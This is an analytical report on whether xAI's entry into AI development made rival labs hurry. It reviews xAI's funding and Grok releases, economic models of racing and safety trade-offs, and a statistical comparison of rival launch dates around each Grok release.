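# Whether xAI's entry intensified the frontier AI race

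## xAI's entry and how its effect on rivals can be judged

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023 to compete with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It develops Grok, a family of large language models (systems that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text of their own), and offers Grok through its own apps and through the social network X. Musk brought money, a famous name and a wish to move quickly into a market that was already in a hurry. People who worry about the safety of AI ask whether his arrival made the other developers hurry more, since a developer under pressure may release a system before it has tested it properly. The conduct at issue is of four sorts: when rivals release models, how much they spend on computing, how much safety work they do, and what terms they can insist on with customers and governments.

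### The race that xAI joined

OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and it attracted an enormous number of users within weeks. In February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, and Meta released a language model called LLaMA to researchers. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, the most capable model at the time. Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, released its model Claude on the same day.

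This was a race in the sense required for the argument about xAI, meaning that each developer gained from arriving earlier than the others, whatever pace it would have chosen alone. A company can sincerely want more time and still hurry, because a rival that arrives first may take the customers, the staff and the investors' money.

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. xAI's launch post, *Announcing Grok* (2023), compared the first Grok with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and a start-up called Inflection. xAI was therefore an added racer, meaning a developer that joins an existing race. Whether its entry made the other five companies move faster than they otherwise would have is an open question.

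### From incorporation to SpaceX

Musk had co-founded the leading company, OpenAI, as a non-profit in 2015. Fortune (2023) reported that by 2023 he regarded it as "effectively controlled" by Microsoft, its biggest investor. He incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, with eleven researchers as co-founders.

An open letter dated thirteen days later, 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology. Musk signed it, but the leading developers did not pause. Sceptics thought that he wanted time to catch up. A kinder reading is that he would have preferred everyone to stop and entered because nobody would. His signature fits both readings, but it is evidence only about Musk, not about how his rivals behaved.

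Musk publicly announced xAI on 12 July 2023, and the company released the first Grok to a limited group of users that November. The main versions followed four to eight months apart.

| Model | Date | What xAI or Musk claimed for it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 3 November 2023 | Ahead of GPT-3.5 and behind GPT-4 on four standard tests |
| Grok-1.5 | Late March 2024 | Better reasoning, and room for much longer documents |
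| Grok-2 | August 2024 | Ahead of Claude 3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo on some tests |
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | Ahead of OpenAI's o1 and of DeepSeek in mathematics, science and coding |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Ahead of rival models on benchmark tests |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | Fewer factual errors than earlier versions |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | In the class of Anthropic's Opus models, but faster and cheaper |

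These are the company's own claims, and rivals disputed some of them. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of xAI* records that an OpenAI researcher accused xAI of inflating Grok 3's scores, which xAI denied. The complaint was about a chart on which xAI scored Grok 3 by its most frequent answer in 64 attempts at each problem, but did not score OpenAI's competing model the same way. Independent testers found Grok 3 competitive but uneven.

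Still, the table gives a rough idea of when xAI could have worried its rivals. By its own account, the company was well short of the frontier in 2023, and it first claimed to beat leading rival models in August 2024. A competitor that changed course in response to xAI before then was presumably reacting to what Musk might do, because it had little reason to worry about Grok itself.

Musk set up xAI as a public-benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a declared public purpose alongside profit, but it had dropped that status by May 2024. In March 2025 it absorbed X Corp., the owner of the social network X. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026 in a share swap that valued xAI at $250 billion, and sold shares to the public that June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus for that offering, estimated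 net proceeds of about $74.4 billion and listed more AI computing among their uses.

SpaceX renamed the business SpaceXAI in July 2026. In October it became SpaceX Super Intelligence, after President Trump told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" as their term for AI. In this report, "xAI" refers to the company at every stage.

### How much money, and how much speed

xAI did not start rich. In December 2023 it disclosed $134.7 million of outside funding, a small sum for this industry. The large rounds began in May 2024 with $6 billion, and another $6 billion followed that December. In July 2025, according to the research firm Sacra, the company raised $5 billion in equity and $5 billion in debt. Then in January 2026 xAI (2026) announced a round of $20 billion, against a target of $15 billion. Its law firm's notice, Sullivan & Cromwell's *S&C Advises xAI in Latest $20 Billion Equity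 Financing* (2026), describes that round as equity. Together the rounds come to about $37 billion of equity and $5 billion of debt, nearly all of which arrived within twenty months.

Money on that scale let xAI spend far more than it earned. SpaceX reports the results of xAI and X together as its AI segment. In 2025 the segment had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of about $3.2 billion, so it spent roughly three dollars for every dollar it took in. Its capital expenditure that year, on long-lived assets such as chips, data centres and power supply, was $12.7 billion.

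Much of the revenue had little to do with Grok. The investor Tunguz divides it into advertising on X, subscriptions and computing infrastructure. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reports that the whole segment took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, about a third less than Twitter (now X) once took in by itself in a quarter.

SpaceX restated its earlier accounts as if the companies had always been combined, which produces an AI operating loss of $4.0 billion for 2023. Most of that loss must be X's, because xAI had raised so little by then. Treating the figure as a measure of Musk's early effort in AI would therefore overstate the size of the entrant that rivals faced in its first year.

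xAI advertised its speed, calling Grok "the best we could do with 2 months of training" in its launch post. According to the same post, the company developed Grok-1 over four months, after a smaller prototype, so the two months cover only the last part of the work. Even so, xAI went from public announcement to working product in under four months. On a test of school mathematics problems, Grok-1 scored 62.9%, compared with 57.1% for GPT-3.5 and 92.0% for GPT-4. On a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, Grok-1 scored 73.0%, GPT-3.5 70.0% and GPT-4 86.4%.

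Fortune (2023) noted that it was unclear whether anyone independent had verified the results. xAI also conceded that Grok's training data might have included the test questions. To check, it tested the models on a Hungarian school-leaving exam in mathematics published after it had collected that data, and graded the answers by hand. Grok scored 59%, Claude 2 55% and GPT-4 68%. Grok's score was respectable for an eight-month-old company and made the claim to rapid progress believable.

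xAI built its hardware with the same haste, finishing its first large data centre, Colossus in Memphis, in 122 days. Its forecasts were less reliable. Musk expected Grok 3 by December 2024 and released it in February 2025. xAI said in January 2026 that Grok 5 was in training, and SpaceX was still saying so in June. Musk also denied in January 2024 that xAI was raising money, four months before it closed a round of $6 billion. All this complicates any search for reactions. A rival might have responded to the date that Musk promised, to the date on which the model appeared, or to neither because it had learned to discount what he said.

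By the autumn of 2026 xAI was a supplier to its rivals as well as a competitor. CNA's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* reported third-quarter AI revenue of $7.6 billion. Most of it came from renting computing capacity to other developers, including Anthropic and Google, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google overshadowed Grok. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, noted that this revenue had passed that of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. An account of xAI's influence therefore has to consider both any pressure it puts on rivals to move faster and the computing capacity it rents to them.

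### What would count as evidence

The counterfactual effect of xAI is the difference between what its rivals did and what they would have done had xAI not existed. Only their actual behavior is observable, so what they would have done otherwise has to be inferred. Some kinds of evidence support that inference much better than others.

The best evidence would be a rival's internal document or sworn testimony that gives xAI as the reason for a decision, such as a memo moving a launch forward by three weeks because Grok is about to be released. People write such memos to get a decision made, usually without an outside audience in mind. The lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026, is the kind of event that can reveal such documents. But its best-known disclosure about Grok concerns xAI's use of OpenAI's models. Musk testified that xAI had "partly" used distillation,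 which means training one model on another's output, from those models. His testimony doesn't show whether OpenAI ever changed its pace because of xAI.

A rival's public statement is weaker evidence, because the speaker has chosen the audience. A company that wants quicker permits for a data centre or must defend a rushed launch has reason to talk up the competition. The statement also has to be about the pace of training or releases. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had bought, and cited contract violations by Musk's companies. That decision was about whom to supply, and it does not show whether OpenAI trained or released anything sooner.

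A change of plan that comes right after an xAI event, with no explanation from the company that made it, is weaker evidence still. It is worth little without a record of the earlier plan, such as an announced date or a published budget. Developers need months to train a large model and longer to build a data centre, so a model released three days after a new Grok cannot have been built in response to it. A company can, however, change a launch date, a price or the terms of access within three days. xAI itself reacted to a rival this way in August 2025, when it opened Grok 4 to free users for a limited period within days of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.

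Closeness in time alone is the weakest class of evidence. Suppose that the other developers together release twenty notable models a year, on dates unrelated to xAI. The chance that at least one comes out in the seven days after a given Grok launch is 1 − e^(−20 × 7/365), or about 32%. The chance that this happens at least once over the seven launches in the table above is about 93%. Someone who looks for a rival release just after a Grok release will therefore almost certainly find one, even if no rival was responding to Grok. Timelines Wiki writes that the release of Grok 3 "intensifies AI competition" but cites no decision by a rival as evidence, so the claim belongs in this class.

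### Why attribution is hard

Even good evidence that rivals changed their behavior after xAI's entry does not show that xAI caused the change, because several other forces were pushing the same companies in the same direction over the same years. Statisticians call such forces confounders.

ChatGPT's success is the biggest alternative explanation for rivals' behaviour. It gave developers a reason to speed up and investors a reason to fund them shortly before xAI appeared. GPT-4 came out five days after Musk incorporated the company, so a simple comparison of rivals' behaviour before and after his entry is nearly worthless, because almost everything that happened after xAI's entry also happened after GPT-4. ChatGPT probably helped to create xAI as well. When xAI approached investors in February 2024, it cited OpenAI's growth as a sign of what it might achieve itself. If ChatGPT both led to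 xAI's entry and made its rivals speed up, the two would happen together whether or not either caused the other.

Google's recovery also gave OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to hurry that did not depend on Musk. Google had far more money and users than xAI, and its models had caught up after a weak start with Bard.

Competition with China put pressure on all the American developers at once, and it also distorts the evidence of xAI's effect. A company sounds more public-spirited telling a government that it must move fast to stay ahead of China than admitting that it is moving fast because of Grok. Public statements will therefore tend to understate the effect of a rival like xAI, and the absence of statements naming xAI is only weak evidence that it had no effect.

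In early 2025, three of these possible causes occurred within a month. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model on 20 January. On 10 February xAI and a group of other investors offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, and a week later xAI launched Grok 3. If OpenAI had changed a plan at the end of February, an outsider would have had to choose among all three as explanations. Musk made the bid as a longtime adversary of OpenAI, and he might have found the money for it without owning an AI developer.

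A last difficulty is that no document from a rival could show what other developers would have done with xAI's staff and money if xAI had not existed. By the end of 2024 xAI had hired at least nine people from OpenAI, and its chief engineer came from Google DeepMind. Some of those people would have stayed where they were, and some of the $37 billion would have gone to other developers. Even if one rival were proven to have hurried because of Grok, xAI's entry could still have raised, lowered or barely changed the pace of the whole field.

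## What models of the race predict when a developer is added

Nobody can observe how the race would have gone if xAI had not entered in 2023, but an economist can model the effect of adding a developer. The economist specifies what each developer in a race wants, works out how all of them will behave, then adds one more developer and works it out again. The change in the others' behaviour is the model's estimate of the counterfactual effect, and it is only as reliable as the model's assumptions. In some models a newcomer makes every rival hurry, while in others each rival does less than before or exactly the same amount.

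### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is c − s, so taking more precautions lowers its score. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster.

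Two more numbers, µ and e, describe the race. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. When µ is large, skill mostly decides who wins and a team gains little by skimping on safety, but when µ is small, a reckless team can overtake a more skilful one. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so with e = 0 it does not care who wins, and with e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

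The model's prediction is its Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to the team than a rival's win, so the expected gain from the cut is ε × se/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least as large as en.

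In this model, an extra team raises the danger because it makes each of the others less likely to win. A team's recklessness does damage only if that team wins, so a team that will probably lose has less to fear from taking risks. With µ and e both equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 50% for two teams, 67% for three, 80% for five and 83% for six. The third team adds 17 percentage points, and the sixth adds about three. xAI compared its first model with those of five established companies, so its entry is closer to adding a sixth team than a third.

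The formula contains enmity and the number of teams only as a product, so five teams with an enmity of 0.6 are exactly as dangerous as six teams with an enmity of 0.5. A newcomer could therefore do as much harm by embittering relations in the industry as by adding to the number of teams. This matters for xAI because of Musk's long quarrel with OpenAI. However, the model assumes the same enmity between every pair of teams, so it can't represent a newcomer at odds mainly with one rival.

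The results change if each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Strong teams can then be careful, because they will probably win anyway, and weak teams take the risks. With n teams and enmity e, a team with capability x chooses safety of x/(en − e + 1), up to the maximum of 1. Adding teams lowers the safety each one chooses at a given capability, but it also makes a weak team less likely to win. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 56% to 72% when µ is 1, but lowers it from 3% to 1.3% when µ is 5. An extra team can make the race safer, but in this example only once the risk has already fallen to about 5%.

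In the remaining case, every team knows every other team's capability. The most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on Δ, its lead over the runner-up. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To draw level, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ, and winning would then be worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is enmity. The runner-up stops competing when these two values are equal, at s = Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.4 and the probability of disaster is 60%.

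On average, extra teams raise the danger in this case too, because the top two teams are likely to be closer together when there are more teams. But a newcomer that comes third or lower does not affect the leader's margin or, therefore, its precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the first case, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test scores with their models, as xAI did with Grok-1. The scores are imperfect, but they bring the industry closer to the case in which everybody can see who is second.

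### Whether more rivals mean more investment

A developer can also respond to a rival by spending more. Economists have long studied this response in patent races, where only the first firm to invent something wins the prize.

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race among n identical firms. Each firm pays a sum x at the start and then has a success rate of h(x), which is higher the more it pays. As n rises, each firm invests less, because the payment is spent whether or not it wins and another rival makes winning less likely. The expected wait for the invention, 1/(n × h(x)), still falls, because under Loury's assumptions the extra firm adds more to the industry's combined success rate than the others take away by investing less.

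Lee and Wilde (1980), replying under the same main title, *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed one assumption and reversed the result for each firm. In their model, a firm pays a fixed cost at the start, then spends at a steady rate until some firm wins. A new rival still reduces the firm's chance of winning, but it also makes the race likely to end sooner, so the firm expects to spend for less time. A higher rate of spending therefore costs less in total than it would with fewer rivals, and each firm invests more.

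A frontier developer has both kinds of cost. It must order chips and commit to buildings long before it knows who will be ahead, as in Loury's model. It also pays for researchers, electricity and rented computing month by month, as in Lee and Wilde's. Adding another developer could therefore discourage rivals from building data centres while encouraging them to hire and run more experiments. Loury's model fits only loosely, because a developer that loses the race can still use its data centre to serve customers, or rent it out.

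Another model predicts no effect at all. In *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) assumed that each firm can run as many projects as it likes towards the same innovation, and that two firms that both succeed will compete away all the profit. One more project then adds profit only if every other project fails, whoever owns the others. The total number of projects is therefore the same for any number of firms. If a monopolist would run ten, two firms would run five each. Applied to AI, this would mean that xAI's work displaced work that OpenAI or Google would otherwise have done. However, the assumption about profit fits the industry badly, since several developers sell similar models at the same time and all earn revenue.

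Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, surveyed this literature and found no prediction that holds across markets and technologies. He thought the practical task was to work out which model suits which market. He also found some evidence from actual firms that new products come faster in more competitive markets, and little evidence that monopoly helps.

One argument in his survey is that innovation is worth less to a company that already profits from an old product than to a newcomer, because a better product takes away some of the company's existing profit. This may help explain why a start-up such as xAI would invest so heavily, but it does not show whether the established companies then invest more.

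### More firms, the same chips

The patent-race models don't include the possibility of a catastrophe. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) combines the two lines of work. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises its chance of building AGI first, and spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

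When the same total resources, such as chips and researchers, are divided among more firms, competition leads each firm to devote a larger share of its resources to speed. The industry as a whole then moves faster, and the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe rises.

In the model, a firm that achieves AGI can expect to gain from it only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, but the firms race anyway. In an account of the paper published by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors teach, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

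Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, that a catastrophe is worth −1,000 to every firm, and that the chance of catastrophe is 20% whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000, or −120, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that stays out while a rival builds it can expect −200, so each firm would rather win than let a rival win.

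*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar pressure between the United States and China, where each side undervalues the option to wait because it fears moving second. If two competitors are enough to produce that fear, American AI developers could have felt it well before Musk founded xAI.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make development safer when there are few firms, because each can then pursue speed and safety together, but they make a catastrophe more likely when there are many. Whether the industry was above or below the critical number when xAI arrived depends on quantities nobody has measured, such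 as the true chance of catastrophe.

A newcomer might slow some rivals down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines when firms deploy AI whose risks they do not yet understand. The advantage of going first can lead them to deploy too early, which is more likely when their technologies are more alike. But a firm may instead wait and learn from a rival's deployment. Grok is a large language model like its competitors, which suggests a rush to deploy. A cautious company might still have been glad to let xAI try a risky feature first.

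### Gan's racing hurdle

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026), examines the number of developers in the most detail. It models a future "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing to put into making its AI more capable, puts another 5% into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

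Danger comes from having a powerful model in use and from training a stronger one. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers, so a slower developer knows more about how to control each level of capability when it gets there. Gan defines the value of a month as the danger avoided by one more month of delay. He measures it in cumulative hazard, H, which he converts into a probability of catastrophe with the formula 1 − e^(−H). A value of 1% means another month of delay lowers H by 0.01.

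A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them hope to earn. When one of N equal developers speeds up, it puts the prospects of all N at risk but considers only its own. The danger its speed creates for the others is the hazard externality. But the developer keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier, including a better chance of becoming the market leader.

The racing hurdle is the reduction in danger that a developer demands before it accepts one more month of delay. Gan's formula for it is

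Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB)

where

- N is the number of developers;
- r is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, because money now is worth more than money later;
- κ (kappa) is the strength of the link between arriving early and winning, with each month of head start multiplying a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ;
- Π (capital pi) is the prize for commercial leadership, which one developer wins;
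- B is the value of a developer's business without the prize.

For three developers, Gan uses r = 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and Π = 3B. Arriving a month earlier is then worth 0.25% to a developer because it gets its money sooner and another 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize improve, for a total of 2.75%. But the developer counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, so it will accept a month of delay only if the value of that month is at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. If a common rule slowed all three together, the threshold would be only 0.25%, since no developer would lose ground to another.

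A higher hurdle means a faster race, at least where the value of a month rises with the pace of research. The results for different numbers of developers follow.

| Developers | Racing hurdle, a month | Share of computing in research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

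These figures are based on scenario inputs, not on estimates of the real danger. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that three racing developers would put half of their computing into research and set κ to match, so the middle row is an input and only the other two are calculated from the model.

The hurdle depends heavily on the assumed probability of catastrophe at full speed. If that probability is 25% instead of 75%, the hurdle for three developers drops from 8.3% to 1.7%. If it is below about 11.8%, no value of κ produces the assumed race, because impatience and the hazard externality are enough to push developers beyond it. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5% to 10%. Gan argues that his figure should be higher than theirs because it applies only if a full-speed takeoff happens.

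The model also depends on safety research making progress during a delay. If it made none, slowing down would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer, and even a common rule would not slow anyone. If safety research were three-quarters as productive as Gan assumes, three developers would already put 95% of their computing into research, the most the model allows, so a fourth could not make them go any faster.

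Gan estimates how much of the danger comes from competing for the prize and how much from ignoring the harm to others. He removes each force in turn and compares the result with a common rule. Competition accounts for 91% of the difference in catastrophe probability if he removes it first, but only 39% if he first makes developers count the harm to others. The average is 65%, or 44% with the lower estimate of danger. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that ignores most of the danger will take more risk for the same prize.

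Gan holds safety work at a fixed share, so in his main results an added racer affects the pace of development but not safety budgets. Armstrong and colleagues instead fix capability and let teams choose their precautions. xAI's entry could have led a rival to speed up its research or to cut safety tests, and either could have happened without the other.

### How well these models fit xAI

The predicted effect of xAI's entry depends on how many developers were already racing. In Gan's baseline, four developers have reached the 95% limit and a fifth changes nothing. If all five companies in xAI's launch post were serious competitors, a sixth would change nothing either. If only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were, xAI's entry as the fourth developer raises the probability of catastrophe in the model from 75% to 81%.

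The table also assumes that the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same however many developers there are. Gan makes this assumption to isolate the effect of competition, but it implies that each developer's own work becomes less dangerous whenever another one joins. xAI's arrival did not make OpenAI's next model any safer, so fixing the danger per developer seems more natural here.

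Gan also works out that version, with the danger per developer set at its three-developer level. The hurdle becomes 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)Π/(Π + NB). His numbers give 7.5% a month for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. It falls after three because a developer with many rivals has a smaller chance of winning the prize to improve on. Each developer may then put a smaller share of its computing into research when a new one joins. The total danger still rises in all the cases that Gan calculated, up to five developers, because the new developer is another source of it.

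A newcomer can add to the danger through its own work even as its rivals slow down slightly. xAI could therefore have made AI more dangerous even if its rivals did not speed up, and evidence that Grok was dangerous would not show that they did.

The main results all assume equal competitors, whereas xAI has usually trailed. Gan does not solve the unequal race, but his contest formula gives a rough idea of its effects. If three level developers each have a one-in-three chance of the prize and a fourth joins a year behind, the newcomer has a chance of about 12% and each leader's chance falls to about 29%. With the danger per developer fixed, the part of each leader's hurdle that comes from the contest moves from 7.5% to 7.4% a month, so the leaders have almost the same reason to hurry as before.

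The same calculation gives the laggard a figure of only 5.2%. xAI should therefore have been the least hurried company in the field, which is hard to reconcile with its heavy spending. Perhaps Musk valued the prize more than his rivals did, or wanted to keep OpenAI from winning it, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. Or he may have expected to catch up. xAI built so quickly that it could plausibly have closed a one-year gap, and rivals planning their next models had to consider how advanced xAI would be when those models were ready.

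The models also differ on what a newcomer brings. Gan assumes that each new developer adds computing to what the industry already has, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the total fixed. xAI falls between the two. At least some of its capital would probably not have gone to another AI developer, but it spent the money on the same kinds of chips that its rivals wanted and hired some of their researchers. Chipmakers can expand production over a few years, while experienced researchers take longer to train. In the short run, a fixed total is therefore the more accurate assumption, and chips bought by xAI could leave fewer for a rival.

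A new developer that takes resources from a rival should slow that rival down, even if the added competition makes the rival devote more of its remaining resources to speed. By autumn 2026, xAI was also supplying resources to rivals by renting computing to Anthropic and Google. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm bring AGI sooner, so xAI may have sped up its rivals more by renting them computing than by competing with them.

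### When an added racer would matter

For these models of the race to apply, rivals must have expected xAI to come close to the front when they made their decisions, however good Grok turned out to be. Independent test scores from the months before a rival's launch are some evidence of what it expected, as is any internal forecast of when the next Grok would appear and how well it would perform.

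They must also have had room to go faster. A developer with a finished model waiting for several more weeks of tests could respond to another competitor by releasing it sooner, but one that was already training the largest model its chips allowed and releasing it as soon as it worked could not speed up. Evidence that developers used this room would include a launch earlier than planned, a shorter period of testing, or computing power moved from serving customers to research.

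A lead must also be worth something. In Gan's model the hurdle depends heavily on κ. With three developers, halving κ cuts the share of computing used for research from 50% to 8%, and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. If customers switch easily to whichever model is currently best, a few weeks' head start over Grok brings little lasting advantage. Long contracts, or users who stay with the first product they try, would make that head start more valuable.

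Finally, the newcomer must add resources to the industry rather than divert them from rivals. If investors put money into xAI instead of OpenAI, the industry gained a competitor but little capacity, whereas if they funded both companies, it gained capacity too. Rivals' spending is a poor test on its own, because in theory it could rise or fall. A cut in their investment after xAI arrived would fit Loury's model, in which each firm spends less but the invention still comes sooner.

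## Whether rivals released models sooner because of Grok

Developers can change launch dates faster than most of their other plans, so if Grok made rivals hurry, the effect should appear first in launch dates.

### How a rival's launch can move a date

After training a model and before launching it, a developer tests it, adjusts how it answers, builds it into products and secures enough computing power to run it for users. These steps take no fixed amount of time. Managers decide when the model is ready, and a competitor's launch can change their decision.

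Rival developers may worry about losing attention, because journalists and users try whatever is new, and a company that launches just after another has to share the coverage. They may also worry about losing customers. A business that builds software on one company's model can often switch to another's with little work, so a better or cheaper competitor can take sales from its first day.

A lead on benchmarks doesn't last long either. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and each new record has beaten the last by about two points on average. At that pace, a company that held back a finished model two points better than anything on sale would lose its lead in about seven weeks and could no longer advertise the model as the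 best in the world.

The same worry can delay a launch. A developer whose model would come second may hold it back for more work, or wait until excitement about a competitor has died down. So a rival that reacted to Grok did not necessarily speed up.

### What rivals released around each Grok launch

The table lists what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released within 30 days of four Grok launches, using Epoch AI's dates for the rivals' models.

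| Grok launch | Rivals' releases in the 30 days before | Rivals' releases in the 30 days after | Do press reports attribute the timing to xAI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, 17 February 2025 | Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (21 January), Gemini 2.0 Pro and Flash (5 February). OpenAI: o3-mini (31 January) | Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February). OpenAI: GPT-4.5 (27 February). Google: Gemma 3 (12 March) | No. OpenAI's chief executive promised earlier releases, but in response to DeepSeek |
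| Grok 4, 9 July 2025 | OpenAI: o3-pro (10 June). Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash (17 June) | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.1 (5 August). OpenAI: gpt-oss (5 August), GPT-5 (7 August) | No |
| Grok 4.1, 17 November 2025 | OpenAI: GPT-5.1 (13 November) | Google: Gemini 3 Pro (18 November), Gemini 3 Flash (17 December). Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November). OpenAI: GPT-5.2 (11 December) | No. OpenAI changed its priorities after Gemini 3 |
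| Grok 4.5, 8 July 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5 (9 June), Claude Sonnet 5 (30 June) | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 (9 July). Google: Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite (21 July). Anthropic: Claude Opus 5 (24 July) | No. US government requests had delayed GPT-5.6 |

Journalists often described these launches as moves in a race. VentureBeat called Grok 3 "a significant escalation", and Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* placed xAI in an "accelerating race" with OpenAI and Anthropic. Republic World's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.5 Ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Debut* said the launch "further intensifies competition". None of them reported that a rival had changed a release date because of Grok.

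Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 came out only a day apart because OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, which it had planned to launch in June. According to CNA, it did so after the US government raised national security concerns about the misuse of powerful AI. Republic World reports that the government wanted more testing, while Axios' *Scoop* on Grok 4.5 reports that the Trump administration had asked for a limited release first. The accounts differ on what the government requested, but they all attribute the delay to the government. Without those requests, GPT-5.6 would probably have come out before Grok 4.5, and an observer looking only at dates might have concluded that xAI was responding to OpenAI.

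OpenAI also had little reason to fear Grok 4.5. xAI charged $2 per million tokens (short pieces of text) read and $6 per million written. The next day, OpenAI launched three versions of GPT-5.6. One of them, Luna, cost $1 and $6 for the same amounts and scored 156.2 on the ECI, against 153.9 for Grok 4.5. CNA quoted Luna's price on the day Grok 4.5 appeared, so OpenAI had probably set that price without knowing what xAI would charge.

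### How much coincidence to expect

Every row of the table would have contained at least one rival release whatever dates xAI had chosen. Each row covers 61 days, and from January 2025 to August 2026 the three rivals never went more than 50 days without releasing a model on Epoch AI's list.

A better test is whether rivals launched more often around Grok's launches than at other times. If everything a company releases on one day counts as one launch, rivals made 21 launches in the 244 days the table covers, or one every 11.6 days. They made 25 in the 323 days between the table's periods, or one every 12.9 days. If Grok's launches had no bearing on theirs, about 20 launches would have fallen within the table's periods, one fewer than the actual number.

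Rivals launched more often after Grok than before it, by 13 launches to 8. If each launch were equally likely to fall on either side, at least 13 of the 21 would come afterwards about 19% of the time. The evidence is even weaker than this, because the calculation treats the launches as independent and some of them belonged together. OpenAI released gpt-oss and GPT-5 within two days of each other, presumably as parts of one plan.

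The same kind of test works for models that set a new ECI record, which are the launches that matter most in a race. Epoch AI counts 17 models that took the lead from February 2024 through June 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "changed hands 17 times", but OpenAI often broke its own record. By Epoch AI's later figures, the lead passed from one company to another nine times.

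Seventeen new leaders in 28 months is about 0.6 a month, or 0.28 every 14 days. If they arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance that a given 14-day period contains at least one is 1 − e^(−0.28), or 24%. The chance that the leading company changes in such a period is about 14%.

A new leader appeared within 14 days after one of the four Grok launches in the table, which is the rate expected by chance. That leader was Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released the day after Grok 4.1.

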